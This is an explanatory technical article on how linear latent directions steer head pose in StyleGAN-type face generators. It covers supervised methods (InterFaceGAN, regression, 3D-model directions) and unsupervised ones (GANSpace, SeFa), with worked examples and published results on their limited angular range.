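# Linear latent directions for head pose in GANs and their limited angular range

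## Head angles, face generators and latent codes

A StyleGAN-type face generator turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a realistic picture of a person who does not exist. Adding a certain fixed vector, called a latent direction for head pose, to the code turns the head to one side, and subtracting it turns the head to the other. These directions work well over moderate angles, and one vector works for many different faces, but at larger angles the face distorts or becomes a different person's.

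*Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (Shen, Gu and colleagues, 2019) showed early on that linear edits work only over a limited range. It used PGGAN, a forerunner of StyleGAN trained on celebrity portraits, which generates a face from a code of 512 random numbers. The edit adds a vector of length one, multiplied by some amount α, to that code. With a vector for pose, small values of α gradually turn the head while the person stays the same. Large values change the appearance severely, and beyond about five units the result no longer looks like the original person. The paper illustrates this collapse with a direction for gender but describes it as a general effect. *Hijack-GAN* (Wang, Yu and Fritz, 2020) found a similar limit for pose. It turned generated heads in a thousand tiny steps, recalculating the direction at each one, and still produced artifacts when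 the pose was forced past certain angles.

Possible causes are that the training photographs contain few such views, that the latent code has left the region the generator was trained on, or that the vector changes identity along with pose. Also, unlike age or hair length, an angle returns to its starting point after a full turn.

### Yaw, pitch and roll

Three angles describe a head's orientation relative to a camera. Yaw is the turn to the left or right, as in shaking the head. Pitch is the nod up or down, and roll is the tilt towards a shoulder. All three are zero when the face points straight at the lens with the eyes level. At a yaw of 30° both eyes are still visible, at 90° the face is in profile, and at 180° the back of the head faces the camera.

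Yaw is periodic, so a yaw of 370° is the same pose as a yaw of 10°. But each step along a fixed vector takes the latent code farther from its starting point. A generator could in principle produce the same image from two distant codes, but adding a fixed vector to the code does not guarantee this.

Portraits mostly avoid the difficulty because they cover only part of the circle. *Generative Fields* (He, Henderson and Pugeault, 2025) defines all three angles between −90° and +90°, which excludes the back of the head. Within that range an angle behaves like an ordinary number, since the two ends never meet. StyleGAN's own faces cover an even narrower range, and *FreeStyleGAN* (Leimkühler and Drettakis, 2021) reports only frontal and moderately oblique views. Photographs outside that range cause problems even when the edit isn't meant to turn the head. *Transforming Facial Weight of Real Images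 by Editing Latent Space of StyleGAN* (2020) describes a face in side profile that came out deformed when the edit was meant only to make it thinner, and suggests that the generator may be limited beyond frontal and three-quarter views.

### From random numbers to a face

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two neural networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator learns to tell those images from real photographs. Each time the discriminator succeeds, training adjusts the generator to make its images harder to distinguish from photographs. No one supplies head angles during training. The generator learns to vary head pose because pose varies in the photographs, and any control over pose that its code offers is a by-product of learning to imitate them.

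*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN, which inserts an extra stage between the random numbers and the picture.

1. The program draws a random vector z of 512 numbers.
2. A mapping network of eight layers turns z into another vector of 512 numbers, w.
3. For each of 18 layers in the part that draws the image, a learned linear formula turns w into a "style". A style holds two numbers, a scale and a shift, for every feature map, that is, for every grid of intermediate values in that layer.
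4. The drawing starts from a small 4×4 grid that is the same for every face. Two layers work at this size, two at 8×8, and so on up to 1024×1024. Each layer standardises its feature maps and then applies its style.

If x is one feature map with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the layer replaces x with s·(x − μ)/σ + b, where s and b are the scale and shift from the style. Standardising x removes the previous layer's scale and shift, so each style acts mainly on its own layer. Separate random noise determines details such as the placement of single hairs, and Karras and colleagues found that it does not affect pose. StyleGAN2, which most of the later experiments use, changes the formula for applying styles but keeps the same overall design.

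This design gives three sets of codes. Z is the space of random inputs z, and W is the space of intermediate codes w. In ordinary use all 18 layers receive the same w, but an editor can give each layer its own. W+ is the space of these 18-part codes, each of which has 18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers.

The step from Z to W matters for straight directions. Codes in Z follow a fixed bell-shaped distribution, but the faces they produce have to match the frequencies in the training photographs. If the training set has no long-haired men, as in an example from Karras and colleagues, the relation between Z and facial features has to curve so that no random code produces that combination. A straight path through Z then mixes changes in hair length and sex. W has no prescribed distribution, so the mapping network can undo much of this curvature. Karras and colleagues argue that training pushes it to do so,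 because realistic faces should be easier to generate from a code whose properties vary separately.

### Why the early layers set the pose

Turning a head moves the nose, eyes, jaw and hair together. The early layers can do this because each cell of a 4×4 grid covers a quarter of the picture's width. Karras and colleagues tested which features different layers control by mixing the styles of two faces. When they took the 4×4 and 8×8 styles from face B and the rest from face A, the result had B's pose, face shape and glasses with A's colouring and finer features. When they took only the 16×16 and 32×32 styles from B, the result kept A's pose.

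He and colleagues calculated how large a patch of the finished picture a single unit in each layer can influence. In a generator of 256×256 pixel images, a unit feeding the third layer influences a patch of 251×251 pixels, nearly the whole picture, while a unit feeding the eleventh influences a patch of 11×11. The faces measure about 142 pixels from temple to temple, so no unit in the late layers can move a whole head.

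They then copied pose and expression from reference photographs onto generated faces, changing only chosen layers. Changing the first three layers gave the lowest pose error of the five arrangements (a mean squared error of 0.67), but matched the reference expression less well than changing the first eight. Surprisingly, changing only the late layers gave a smaller pose error (0.84) than changing only the middle layers (1.21). He and colleagues explain that the late layers matched the pose by tearing the face. A pose estimator can evidently return a good angle for a ruined face, which is a reason to be careful with pose errors reported without a check on the images.

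The boundary between the layers that control pose and the rest is also approximate. Karras and colleagues locate pose in the first four layers, while Leimkühler and Drettakis varied the first six with the viewpoint and held the other twelve constant. The early layers also affect the shape of the face, but keeping them fixed does not guarantee that the person's identity is preserved. *Toward individual-level calibration in affect recognition with perceptual adjustment queries* (2026) froze the coarse layers of W+ while changing a face's expression, and the result still looked like a different person.

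### Truncation and inversion

Most published StyleGAN faces are made with truncation, which pulls each latent code w towards w̄, the average of many codes. It replaces w with w̄ + ψ(w − w̄), where ψ is between 0 and 1. Setting ψ to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 0 gives the same average face every time. Values in between give better-looking but less varied pictures. In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) name 0.5 and 0.7 as common choices and use 0.7 to generate test faces with the later StyleGAN3.

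Truncation affects pose too. Karras and colleagues noticed that a negative ψ, which moves the code past the average to the opposite side, often flips the viewpoint. The average face must therefore look roughly into the camera, and pulling codes towards it should bring heads closer to the front. If yaw were exactly proportional to the code's displacement from the average along some direction, a head at 30° would move to 15° at ψ = 0.5. Any figure for how far generated heads turn therefore depends on ψ.

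Editing a real photograph first requires inversion, which means finding a code from which the generator reproduces the photograph. Shen and colleagues describe two methods. One adjusts a starting code until the generated image matches the photograph, and the other trains a second network, an encoder, to estimate the code directly. Either method can use W or W+, and Nitzan, Gal and colleagues (2021) describe the trade-off in *LARGE*. W is too small to reproduce many photographs accurately. W+ reproduces them better, but its codes respond less well to directions found in W. Leimkühler and Drettakis write that a StyleGAN code can represent almost any image, even one far from the training photographs, but that the image then edits poorly. An accurate reconstruction of a profile photograph is therefore weak evidence that the generator has learned to generate profiles.

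Inversion itself alters the image. Cuellar and colleagues passed their generated faces through an encoder before turning the heads, and even the reconstructions with no turn differed slightly from the originals, so they had to correct their error curves for the difference.

### What landmark alignment leaves to steer

The generators were trained mostly on two collections, CelebA-HQ, which contains portraits of celebrities, and Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), which contains 70,000 photographs from Flickr. Software aligned the faces in both collections before training. Leimkühler and Drettakis describe the procedure for FFHQ, which starts with a detector marking 68 points on the face, such as the corners of the eyes and the outline of the lips. The software reduces these points to one position for each eye and one for the mouth. It uses the three positions to compute the centre, size and tilt of a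 square, then crops the square and resamples it as an upright image.

The square tilts with the head, so setting it upright removes the roll. Roll is a rotation within the plane of the picture, where the software is free to shift, scale and rotate. These operations can't remove yaw and pitch, which turn the head out of the plane. Wang and colleagues worked with generators trained on CelebA-HQ, whose faces are aligned by the eyes. The generators were therefore trained on hardly any tilted heads, and Wang and colleagues judged it "almost impossible to control the roll axis", though they could steer yaw and pitch smoothly.

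Alignment also changes what yaw looks like. Fully describing a camera takes at least seven numbers: three for position, three for rotation and one for field of view. Leimkühler and Drettakis find that alignment leaves only two rotations and the field of view free. Because the eyes and mouth have to stay near fixed places in the frame, a turn of the head comes with a compensating shift and change of scale. A StyleGAN "yaw" direction controls the turn, shift and scale together, so its images differ somewhat from those of a head rotating in front of a fixed camera.

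### Directions, steering and readout

With these pieces in place, the edit itself takes one line:

w′ = w + αn

Here the latent direction n is a vector of length one, and α is the distance to move along it. The same n has to work for every starting code w. In Z the formula is the same, with z in place of w. In W+ an editor can add n to all 18 parts of the code or only to the early ones.

The idea is older than StyleGAN. Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained a generator of small images on about 350,000 face crops from the web. They averaged the codes of a few faces looking left and a few looking right, four averaged samples in all, and used the difference between the two sides as a "turn" vector. Adding fractions of this vector to random codes turned the heads. Averaging was important because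 the codes of two single faces differ in everything that distinguishes the faces. In related experiments with other properties, Radford and colleagues found that single examples gave unstable results, while averages of three gave consistent ones. They showed the change in pose in pictures but did not measure it in degrees.

Variants of this recipe are still in use. *Motion Transfer-Enhanced StyleGAN for Generating Diverse Macaque Facial Expressions* (2025) turns macaques' heads using a vector between codes labelled by head orientation. *Pose and Facial Expression Transfer by using StyleGAN* (2025) uses, as a baseline, the difference between the codes of two frames from one video. Identity then largely cancels without averaging, but the vector captures changes in both expression and pose. Shen and colleagues instead fitted a boundary between left-facing and right-facing codes and took n perpendicular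 to it.

The methods above are all steering, which goes from code to image. Readout estimates an angle from either the image or the code. An image readout runs a pose-estimating network on the image and returns degrees. A code readout uses the code alone. Nitzan and colleagues compute d = n·w + b, the signed distance of the code w from a plane perpendicular to n, where the constant b can place the zero at a frontal face. They convert d into degrees with a linear formula, which they can fit to as few as two labelled images.

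Only the image can show whether steering has turned the head, because a code readout changes by the same amount either way. Moving the code by αn changes the distance from d to n·(w + αn) + b, which equals d + α exactly because n has length one. This holds even when the image no longer shows a recognizable face.

Cuellar and colleagues moved each face along a ready-made pose direction, using eleven settings from −5 to 5. A face-recognition system missed more true matches as the setting moved away from zero. The settings are distances in latent space, and converting them to degrees would require a readout of head angle. The extra misses could come from the turned head, which the experiment set out to study, or from the edit making the face look less like the original person.

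## Pose directions learned from labelled faces

A turn vector averaged from a few faces depends on which faces someone chooses. Shen and colleagues reduced that dependence by automatically scoring half a million generated faces and fitting a boundary between heads turned left and heads turned right. Their method, InterFaceGAN, also works for age, smiles, glasses and gender. They took most of their measurements on PGGAN. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) repeated many of them on StyleGAN in the longer journal version, *InterFaceGAN*.

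### How InterFaceGAN finds a direction

1. Draw 500,000 random codes and generate a face from each.
2. Score each face for yaw. A network trained on labelled celebrity photographs locates five landmarks: the eyes, the nose and the two corners of the mouth. Their positions reveal the yaw, because the nose sticks out and so shifts towards one side of the face as the head turns.
3. Sort the faces by score. Keep the 10,000 highest, which face furthest right, and the 10,000 lowest, which face furthest left.
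4. Train a linear support vector machine on a random 70% of these, 14,000 codes, each with the label "left" or "right". Keep the other 6,000 for testing.
5. Take the vector perpendicular to the resulting boundary and scale it to length one. This is the latent direction n.

Step 3 discards 96% of the faces. Shen and colleagues did this because the scoring network makes mistakes on ambiguous cases, which for pose are presumably heads that face almost straight ahead. Discarding these faces also makes the classification easy. In Z, the component of a random code along any fixed direction follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If yaw were proportional to the component along n, the top 2% of faces would lie above 2.05 and the bottom 2% below −2.05, leaving a gap of about four units between the two groups.

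A linear support vector machine finds a flat boundary between two groups of points. In two dimensions the boundary is a line, in three a plane, and in 512 a hyperplane, which is the set of codes z that satisfy v·z + b = 0 for some vector v and constant b. Many hyperplanes can separate the same two groups, and the support vector machine picks the one with the widest margin on either side. If yᵢ is +1 for a right-facing head and −1 for a left-facing one, training minimises

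½|v|² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(v·zᵢ + b))

The margin is 2/|v| wide, so minimising the first term widens it. The sum penalises every code that lies inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary, and the constant C sets the weight of those penalties. Codes outside the margin on the correct side add nothing, so the codes nearest the boundary, called support vectors, determine its position. Dividing v by its length gives n.

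This formula does not include the angle in degrees. Heads at 25° and 60° both have the label +1, so training treats them the same.

### What the accuracy figures test

On PGGAN, the pose boundary correctly classified all 6,000 held-out codes and 90.3% of the remaining 480,000. Pose was the easiest of the five attributes to classify. On the same 480,000 codes, the gender boundary reached 84.2% accuracy and the age boundary 75.3%.

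A hyperplane in a 512-dimensional space can often separate a thousand codes even if their labels are random, so it is important to test the boundary on new codes. The perfect score on held-out codes rules out this kind of chance separation, but those codes all come from strongly turned heads. The 90.3% score is more informative because it also covers moderately turned and nearly frontal heads. Many of the errors probably occur on nearly frontal heads, where a small mistake in the landmarks or the boundary is enough to swap left and right.

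These figures show that a flat boundary separates left from right. To use n for steering, Shen and colleagues assume something stronger:

f(g(z)) = λ nᵀz

Here g is the generator, f is the function that scores the image for yaw, and λ is a positive constant. The product nᵀz, or n·z, is the signed distance of the code from the boundary. The constant b has dropped out, so the boundary passes through the origin. According to this equation, yaw is proportional to the signed distance, so it changes sign at the boundary and is the same for all codes at the same signed distance.

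The classifier's accuracy tests whether yaw changes sign at the boundary. It is only loose evidence that codes at equal distances from the boundary have equal yaw, and no evidence that equal steps away from it change yaw by equal amounts. For example, one generator might produce heads at 20°, 40° and 60° when the code is one, two and three units from the boundary, while another produces heads at 20°, 32° and 38°. Both would give the same labels and the same accuracy.

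Shen and colleagues support the equation by pointing out that images change smoothly as a code moves along a line, and that the attribute reverses when the distance changes sign. Both observations would hold for either of these imaginary generators, so proportionality remains an assumption. Shen and colleagues suggest that this assumption may be why edits fail over long distances.

### Results on StyleGAN

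For StyleGAN trained on FFHQ, Shen and colleagues fitted separate boundaries in Z and W. Both separated the extreme faces well. On the full set of faces, the Z boundaries did poorly, while the W boundaries did much better and also beat PGGAN's. Shen and colleagues give two explanations for the weak results in Z. The one that fits the gap better is that the generator receives w directly, and W, unlike Z, doesn't have to follow a normal distribution. The other is that the scoring network mislabels ambiguous faces, but mislabelling should affect both spaces alike, so it can't explain the gap between them.

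They also moved 2,000 codes along n and scored the new images. The pose score rose by 0.53 on PGGAN, by 0.47 in StyleGAN's Z space and by 0.51 in its W space, while scores for the other four attributes changed by less than 0.1. Moving a code along n therefore turns the face, and in the pictures the turn is gradual even though training used only two labels. However, the score isn't in degrees, and an average over 2,000 faces doesn't show whether each face turned by the same amount.

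The difference between Z and W is much smaller here than in the classification test. Shen and colleagues also found that edited images from the two spaces looked similar near the boundary, and that W was better mainly over longer distances.

Repeating the test in W with n added to only some of the 18 layers gave the following rises in the pose score.

| Layers changed | Rise in pose score |
|---|---|
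| All 18 | 0.51 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.42 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.20 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.03 |
| 7 and 8 | 0.01 |
| 9 to 18 | 0.00 |

Most of the turn comes from the first two layers, which work on the 4×4 grid. The table also gives slight evidence that the score does not rise in strict proportion to the change in the code. If it did, the effects of changing each group of layers separately would add up to 0.51, the effect of changing all the layers together. They add up to 0.66, so the score must flatten as the change grows, although this could come from the scoring network rather than the head's actual angle.

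### Turning a face to the front

A pose direction can also bring a turned head back to the front. Falkenberg, Ottsen and colleagues (2023), in *Child Face Recognition at Scale*, needed this when they built a dataset of synthetic children's faces with StyleGAN3. They followed the InterFaceGAN procedure in W, again with 500,000 generated faces, but took the yaw labels from Hopenet, a network that estimates head pose. They also kept the top and bottom 10% of faces instead of 2%, so their training set included less extreme heads. To make a face frontal, they removed the part of its code that lies along n:

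w_neutral = w − (wᵀn)n

As an example with three numbers instead of 512, let the code be w = (2, 1, 3) and let n = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length one.

- The component of w along n is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 3 × 0 = 2.
- Two units of n are (1.2, 1.6, 0).
- Subtracting them from w leaves (0.8, −0.6, 3).

The component of the new code along n is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, so the code now lies on the plane through the origin perpendicular to n. The third number hasn't changed, because n's third number is zero. In a real code, everything perpendicular to n also stays the same, ideally including the person's identity.

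The formula works only if frontal faces lie on the plane through the origin. This is plausible in Z, because the codes are spread evenly around the origin and people presumably turn left about as often as right. W has no such symmetry, and its average code need not be at the origin. If the boundary is n·w + b = 0, the correct step is to subtract (n·w + b)n. With b = −0.5 in the example, frontal codes have a component of 0.5 along n, so the simpler formula moves the code half a unit too far.

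### Regression on the angle

Linear regression uses the size of each angle, which a support vector machine discards. Zheng, Huang and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Disentanglement of Linear-Encoded Facial Semantics*, used regression to find pose directions in StyleGAN2 without human labels. Their yaw values came from a network that splits a face image into viewpoint, lighting, surface colour and depth, and learns to do this by rebuilding the image from those parts.

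They drew many pairs of random codes and recorded, for each pair, the difference in code Δw and the difference in yaw Δy. Regression then finds the vector v that minimises the sum of (Δy − v·Δw)² over all pairs. If the rows of a matrix ΔW hold the code differences and a column ΔY holds the yaw differences, the solution is

v = (ΔWᵀΔW)⁻¹ΔWᵀΔY

which requires more pairs than the code has numbers. Zheng and colleagues considered calculating how yaw responds to tiny changes in a single code, but judged that such local estimates would be too sensitive to noise. Regression over many pairs gives one overall slope instead. It relies on the same assumption as InterFaceGAN, that this slope is the same everywhere in W.

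If the components of the codes are uncorrelated and have equal variances, the solution is, up to scale, an average of the code differences weighted by the yaw differences. A pair of heads 40° apart gets twice the weight of a pair 20° apart, and a pair with the same yaw gets no weight. Zheng and colleagues pushed their generator towards this condition by penalizing unequal variances and correlations between the components of W during training.

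When the components of the latent code are correlated or vary by different amounts, a good vector for predicting yaw can differ from a good vector for changing it. Suppose yaw depends only on the first component, but the mapping network tends to produce codes in which the second component rises with the first. Regression gives a vector along the first component alone, which is best for predicting yaw. Subtracting the average left-facing code from the average right-facing code gives a vector that includes some of the second component. Moving along this vector keeps the code closer to combinations that the mapping network actually produces. The two vectors point the same way when the components are uncorrelated and equally variable.

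Regression also supplies a scale, which the support vector machine doesn't. If v·Δw predicts the change in yaw, an editor who wants a change of Δy can add Δy·v/|v|² to the code, though the head may not turn by that amount.

Zheng and colleagues tested their vectors on faces from a generator trained on FFHQ. They compared each code's projection onto v with the head angle that a separate 3D landmark detector measured in the image. The correlation was 0.9458 for yaw and 0.7647 for pitch. A straight line therefore accounts for about 89% of the variation in yaw (0.9458²). They gave no errors in degrees, but if the yaws in the test had a standard deviation of 15°, the typical error would be about 5°.

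The yaw result is consistent with InterFaceGAN's. If distance and yaw were jointly normal, a correlation of 0.9458 would give them the same sign for about nine codes in ten, and the PGGAN boundary classified 90.3% correctly. The generators and code spaces differ, so the match may be partly chance. Both figures come from random faces and measure how well yaw can be read from a code, not how well moving the code changes yaw.

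### Directions from a 3D face model

*Finding Directions in GAN's Latent Space for Neural Face Reenactment* (Bounareli, Argyriou and Tzimiropoulos, 2022) trains its directions on the edited images themselves. The directions are meant for reenactment, giving the face in one picture the pose and expression of the face in another.

They used a 3D face model, which describes the shape of a face as an average shape plus weighted adjustments for identity and expression. A network called DECA estimates the weights and the head's orientation from a picture. Bounareli and colleagues collected the three head angles and twelve expression weights into a list p of 15 numbers, and assumed that

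Δw = AΔp

where A is a matrix with one column for each of the 15 numbers. The yaw column is a latent direction in W+. It contains 8 × 512 = 4,096 numbers, a separate vector for each of the eight layers they chose to change. Training adjusts A while the generator and DECA stay fixed:

1. Generate a source face and a target face from random codes.
2. Use DECA to estimate their parameters, p_s and p_t.
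3. Add A(p_t − p_s) to the source code and generate the edited face.
4. Compare the 3D shape of the edited face with the shape the source person should have in the target's pose and expression, and adjust A to reduce the difference.

In half of the training examples only one of the 15 numbers changes, which discourages the yaw column from also changing pitch or opening the mouth. Training also penalises differences between the source and edited faces, in general appearance and in the features that a face-recognition network extracts. When these two penalties were removed, the pose error on 5,000 pairs of generated faces rose only from 2.4° to 2.5°, but identity similarity fell from 0.52 to 0.42. Evidently, many different vectors turn the head about equally well, and the penalties select ones that better preserve the person's identity. The InterFaceGAN procedure and Zheng and colleagues' regression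 have no comparable step, because they fit the vector without checking edited images.

Because FFHQ varies so little in pose, Bounareli and colleagues did most of this work with a StyleGAN2 generator they had trained further on VoxCeleb, a collection of videos with more varied head positions. In *One-Shot Neural Face Reenactment via Finding Directions in GAN's Latent Space*, Bounareli, Tzelepis and colleagues (2024) later improved the system by training the encoder together with A and correcting the features in one of the generator's layers. The table gives the pose errors of both versions on real video frames, measured as the absolute difference between the intended and resulting angles, averaged over yaw, pitch and roll.

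| Pairs of source and target faces | 2022 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Same person | 1.1° | 0.7° |
| Different people | 1.2° | 0.7° |
| Same person, poses more than 10° apart on average | 1.6° | 0.8° |
| Yaw more than 30° apart, and pitch or roll more than 20° (VoxCeleb1) | 2.0° | 0.9° |
| The same, with VoxCeleb2 | 2.5° | 1.3° |

In the last two rows, a system that did not turn the head would have an average error of at least 16.7°, so the edits achieve nearly all of the intended turn. The method also works on FFHQ faces. Directions trained on an FFHQ generator gave an error of 1.1° on 500 pairs of generated images.

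These results are good, and they are the only ones here in degrees, but they need careful interpretation. An average error of 0.7° over three angles could include an error of 2.1° in yaw if pitch and roll were perfect. The measure of expression error uses the same kind of 3D-model weights that guided training, and if the angles came from the same network, A may have learned to reproduce some of that network's mistakes. The figures also describe whole systems rather than the directions alone. The 2022 version adjusts the generator for each source face, and without that adjustment its error on a smaller test set rose from 1.1° to 1.4°. It also left visible artifacts in extreme poses, which Bounareli and colleagues attribute to inversion, because codes recovered from photographs of strongly turned heads are harder to edit.

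With a 3D model, making a face frontal means requesting angles of zero, so the result doesn't depend on where a boundary lies. Bounareli and colleagues tested this on 250 video frames of different people and reported a rotation error of 1.2° and an identity similarity of 0.60. Two competing methods, pSp and R&R, had errors of 3.0° and 3.5° and similarities of 0.40 and 0.45. The error is presumably the rotation that remains after the edit, although the paper defines it as the rotation between the source and the frontal image, which would be low if the head had barely moved.

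### Pitch

Shen and colleagues used their five landmarks for yaw only. For pitch, Falkenberg and colleagues labelled faces with Hopenet and fitted a second boundary in the same way, between the most raised and most lowered heads. Zheng and colleagues took pitch from the viewpoint that their reconstruction network estimated, and Bounareli and colleagues took it from DECA.

The main evidence that pitch is harder is the correlation of 0.7647 that Zheng and colleagues found, which means a straight line accounts for only 58% of the variation in pitch, compared with 89% for yaw. Zheng and colleagues don't explain the difference, but there are at least two plausible reasons.

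Faces are roughly symmetrical from left to right but not from top to bottom. When a head has no yaw, the nose lies midway between the eyes, whoever the person is, but pitch has no such reference point. Nodding changes the apparent distances between eyes, nose and mouth, but these distances also differ from person to person, so a long nose can look like a slight nod. For the same reason, a boundary between raised and lowered heads need not lie at zero pitch. If people in the photographs tend to lower their chins, a face moved onto that boundary will still look slightly down.

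The other possible reason is that pitch varies less in portraits, so measurement errors make up more of the measured variation. Suppose, for illustration, that a pose estimator is typically wrong by 4° for both angles. If yaw has a standard deviation of 20°, even a perfect latent direction could reach a correlation of at most 0.98 with the measured yaw. If pitch has a standard deviation of 5°, the limit is 0.78. A lower correlation for pitch therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the generator represents pitch less linearly.

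Results from the 3D face model also suggest that pitch need not be harder than yaw. When Bounareli and colleagues applied shifts of various sizes to random codes, the size of the shift correlated at about 0.9 with the measured change in angle, for both pitch and yaw. Their generator had learned from more varied poses, which fits the second explanation, although their training method was also different. Their pitch direction also changed the other angles slightly less than their yaw direction did. Edits meant to change only pitch shifted yaw by 1.0° and roll by 0.7° on average, while edits meant to change only yaw shifted pitch by 1.2° and roll by 1.3°.

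## Pose directions found without labels

The methods in the previous section need an angle or a left-or-right label for every training face. Two methods from 2020, GANSpace and SeFa, find directions without labels. GANSpace finds the directions along which latent codes vary most, and SeFa finds those to which the generator responds most strongly. A person then looks at how each direction changes a face and picks the ones that turn the head.

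### Principal components of the codes

Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, applied principal component analysis to StyleGAN's W space. The first principal component of a set of codes is the direction along which they vary most. The second is the direction of greatest variation among those perpendicular to the first, and so on up to the 512th. If C is the covariance matrix of the codes, the variance along a vector v of length one is vᵀCv, and the components are the vectors that satisfy

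Cv = λv

These are the eigenvectors of C, the vectors v that C only multiplies by a number λ. This number is also the variance along v.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a million random inputs z and pass each one through the mapping network to get w.
2. Compute the principal components of the million codes, which takes about two minutes on a good desktop computer.
3. Add some amount of one component to a code, in all layers or only in some, and generate the image.
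4. Look at the result for several faces and name the component after the change.

The procedure would find no preferred direction in Z, because random codes vary equally in every direction. BigGAN, a generator of everyday objects, has no mapping network, so Härkönen and colleagues computed the components of the features in an early layer instead. They then used regression to find the direction in Z that corresponds to each component.

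In StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ, the first component changes a face's apparent gender, and the second turns the head but also changes gender. The model's only large geometric changes are rotations, all in the first three components. No component moves the face across the picture, because alignment removed that variation from the photographs.

Härkönen and colleagues also tried random directions instead of components, and every one mixed pose with appearance. The components separated the two better, especially for cats. Fixing a cat's first eight coordinates and randomising the other 504 left its pose roughly the same but changed its fur and background. The separation was less clean for human faces, where the first few components for FFHQ also changed the person's identity.

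The first 100 components account for 85% of the variance and determine nearly all of a face's overall look. Components are therefore also useful for shortening codes. *DragGANSpace* (2025) uses them in W+ to reduce the number of values an editing program has to optimise.

### Restricting the edit to some layers

When Härkönen and colleagues added the second component to only the first three layers, the head still turned, and gender and identity changed less. This can't fully separate pose from identity, because the early layers affect both, as *StyleRig* (2020), which adds 3D controls to StyleGAN, also found.

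The component that turns the head differs from one generator to another.

| Generator | Training photographs | Component that turns the head | Layers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | FFHQ | 2nd | 1 to 3 |
| StyleGAN | FFHQ | 10th | 1 to 7 |
| StyleGAN | CelebA-HQ | 8th | 1 to 7 |

The first two rows show that the rank of the head-pose component can differ even for the same photographs. Härkönen and colleagues chose the components and layers by hand and did not measure angles. They mention that several components can often produce similar effects. They also compared their StyleGAN edits with InterFaceGAN's by eye and found their own remarkably close, though slightly more entangled overall.

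Something similar happens in newer image generators. *Latent-Identity Tuning in Text-to-Image Personalization Models* (2026) computes principal components of the vectors, or tokens, that represent a person's identity. Components computed from all the tokens together change the whole face coherently, for example its apparent age, but mix several facial parts. Components of a single token are often more specific, and one controls eye colour.

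### Directions from the generator's weights

Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, do without random codes as well. Their method, SeFa, uses only the generator's weights and takes less than a second. It starts from the first transformation that the generator applies to a code:

y = Az + b

In PGGAN, y is the first set of features. In StyleGAN the input is w instead of z, y is the list of styles, and A stacks the matrices of all the layers that the editor wants to change. Moving the code by αn gives

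A(z + αn) + b = y + αAn

The added term αAn does not contain z, so the edit changes y by the same amount for every face. If An is zero, the image doesn't change at all. Shen and Zhou therefore look for the vector n of length one that makes An as long as possible. The squared length of An is

|An|² = nᵀAᵀAn

To maximise this while keeping nᵀn = 1, they subtract the constraint multiplied by an unknown number λ, which gives nᵀAᵀAn − λ(nᵀn − 1). At the maximum, the derivative with respect to n is zero:

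2AᵀAn − 2λn = 0, so AᵀAn = λn

Every candidate is therefore an eigenvector of AᵀA. Multiplying both sides by nᵀ gives |An|² = λ, so the eigenvector with the largest λ changes y most. The next eigenvector changes y most among the directions perpendicular to the first.

For example, let A have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Then AᵀA has the rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), and its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with λ = 9, and (1, −1)/√2, with λ = 1. One unit along the first direction moves y by 3, and one unit along the second moves it by 1.

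*OptGAN* (2022) points out that SeFa is approximately principal component analysis of the weights, while GANSpace analyses the codes. In Z the two methods should nearly agree, because random codes there vary equally in every direction, so the features y vary most along the directions that A stretches most. In W they can differ, because a direction along which codes vary a lot may have little effect on the styles, and vice versa.

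Shen and Zhou compared SeFa with InterFaceGAN on 2,000 PGGAN faces. SeFa's pose direction raised the pose score by 0.51, almost as much as InterFaceGAN's 0.53. It also had small side effects, changing the gender score by −0.11 (against −0.06 for InterFaceGAN) and the age score by −0.07 (against −0.09).

Pose is a favourable case, though, because turning the head changes most of the picture. SeFa looks for large variations, and Shen and Zhou explain that it found no separate direction for glasses because glasses are not a large variation. The closest was its gender direction, which raised the gender score by 0.55, the age score by 0.46 and the glasses score by only 0.09.

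In a comparison on StyleGAN faces, SeFa raised attribute scores slightly more than GANSpace did (0.38 against 0.33), and users preferred SeFa's edits 59% of the time, but these figures are not specific to pose. In the example images, SeFa's pose edit preserved identity and skin colour better.

A large change in the styles does not always change the image noticeably. Ten people judged SeFa's 50 strongest directions for the first two layers of five StyleGAN-type generators, trained on subjects such as cats, cars and churches. In each generator, they found at most 9 to 15 directions with an obvious or meaningful effect.

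### Greatest variance and best prediction

The direction along which codes vary most need not be the one that best predicts yaw. Suppose a code has two independent numbers, w₁ with a standard deviation of 3 and w₂ with a standard deviation of 1, and that

yaw = 4w₁ + 12w₂ (in degrees)

The first principal component is (1, 0), because w₁ varies more than w₂. Moving along it turns the head by 4° per unit. But w₁ and w₂ each contribute a standard deviation of 12° to yaw, so the component accounts for only half of the variation (a correlation of 0.71). The direction (4, 12), or (0.32, 0.95) at unit length, predicts yaw best. It accounts for all of the variation and is 72° from the first component.

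If w₁ also controls apparent gender, moving along the first component changes gender and pose together, much as the second component in GANSpace does. Moving along the best predictor changes gender less for the same turn. Only the direction (0, 1) turns the head without changing gender. It happens to be the second component here, but neither principal component analysis of yaw-free data nor regression on yaw selects directions for that property.

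The direction of greatest variance is also the best predictor of yaw when yaw depends only on the coordinate along the first principal component. If yaw depends only on the coordinate along a later component, the analysis still finds the right direction but ranks it lower. If codes vary equally in every direction, the directions the analysis finds are arbitrary. Zheng and colleagues trained their generator towards this condition, which simplifies regression but would make GANSpace useless.

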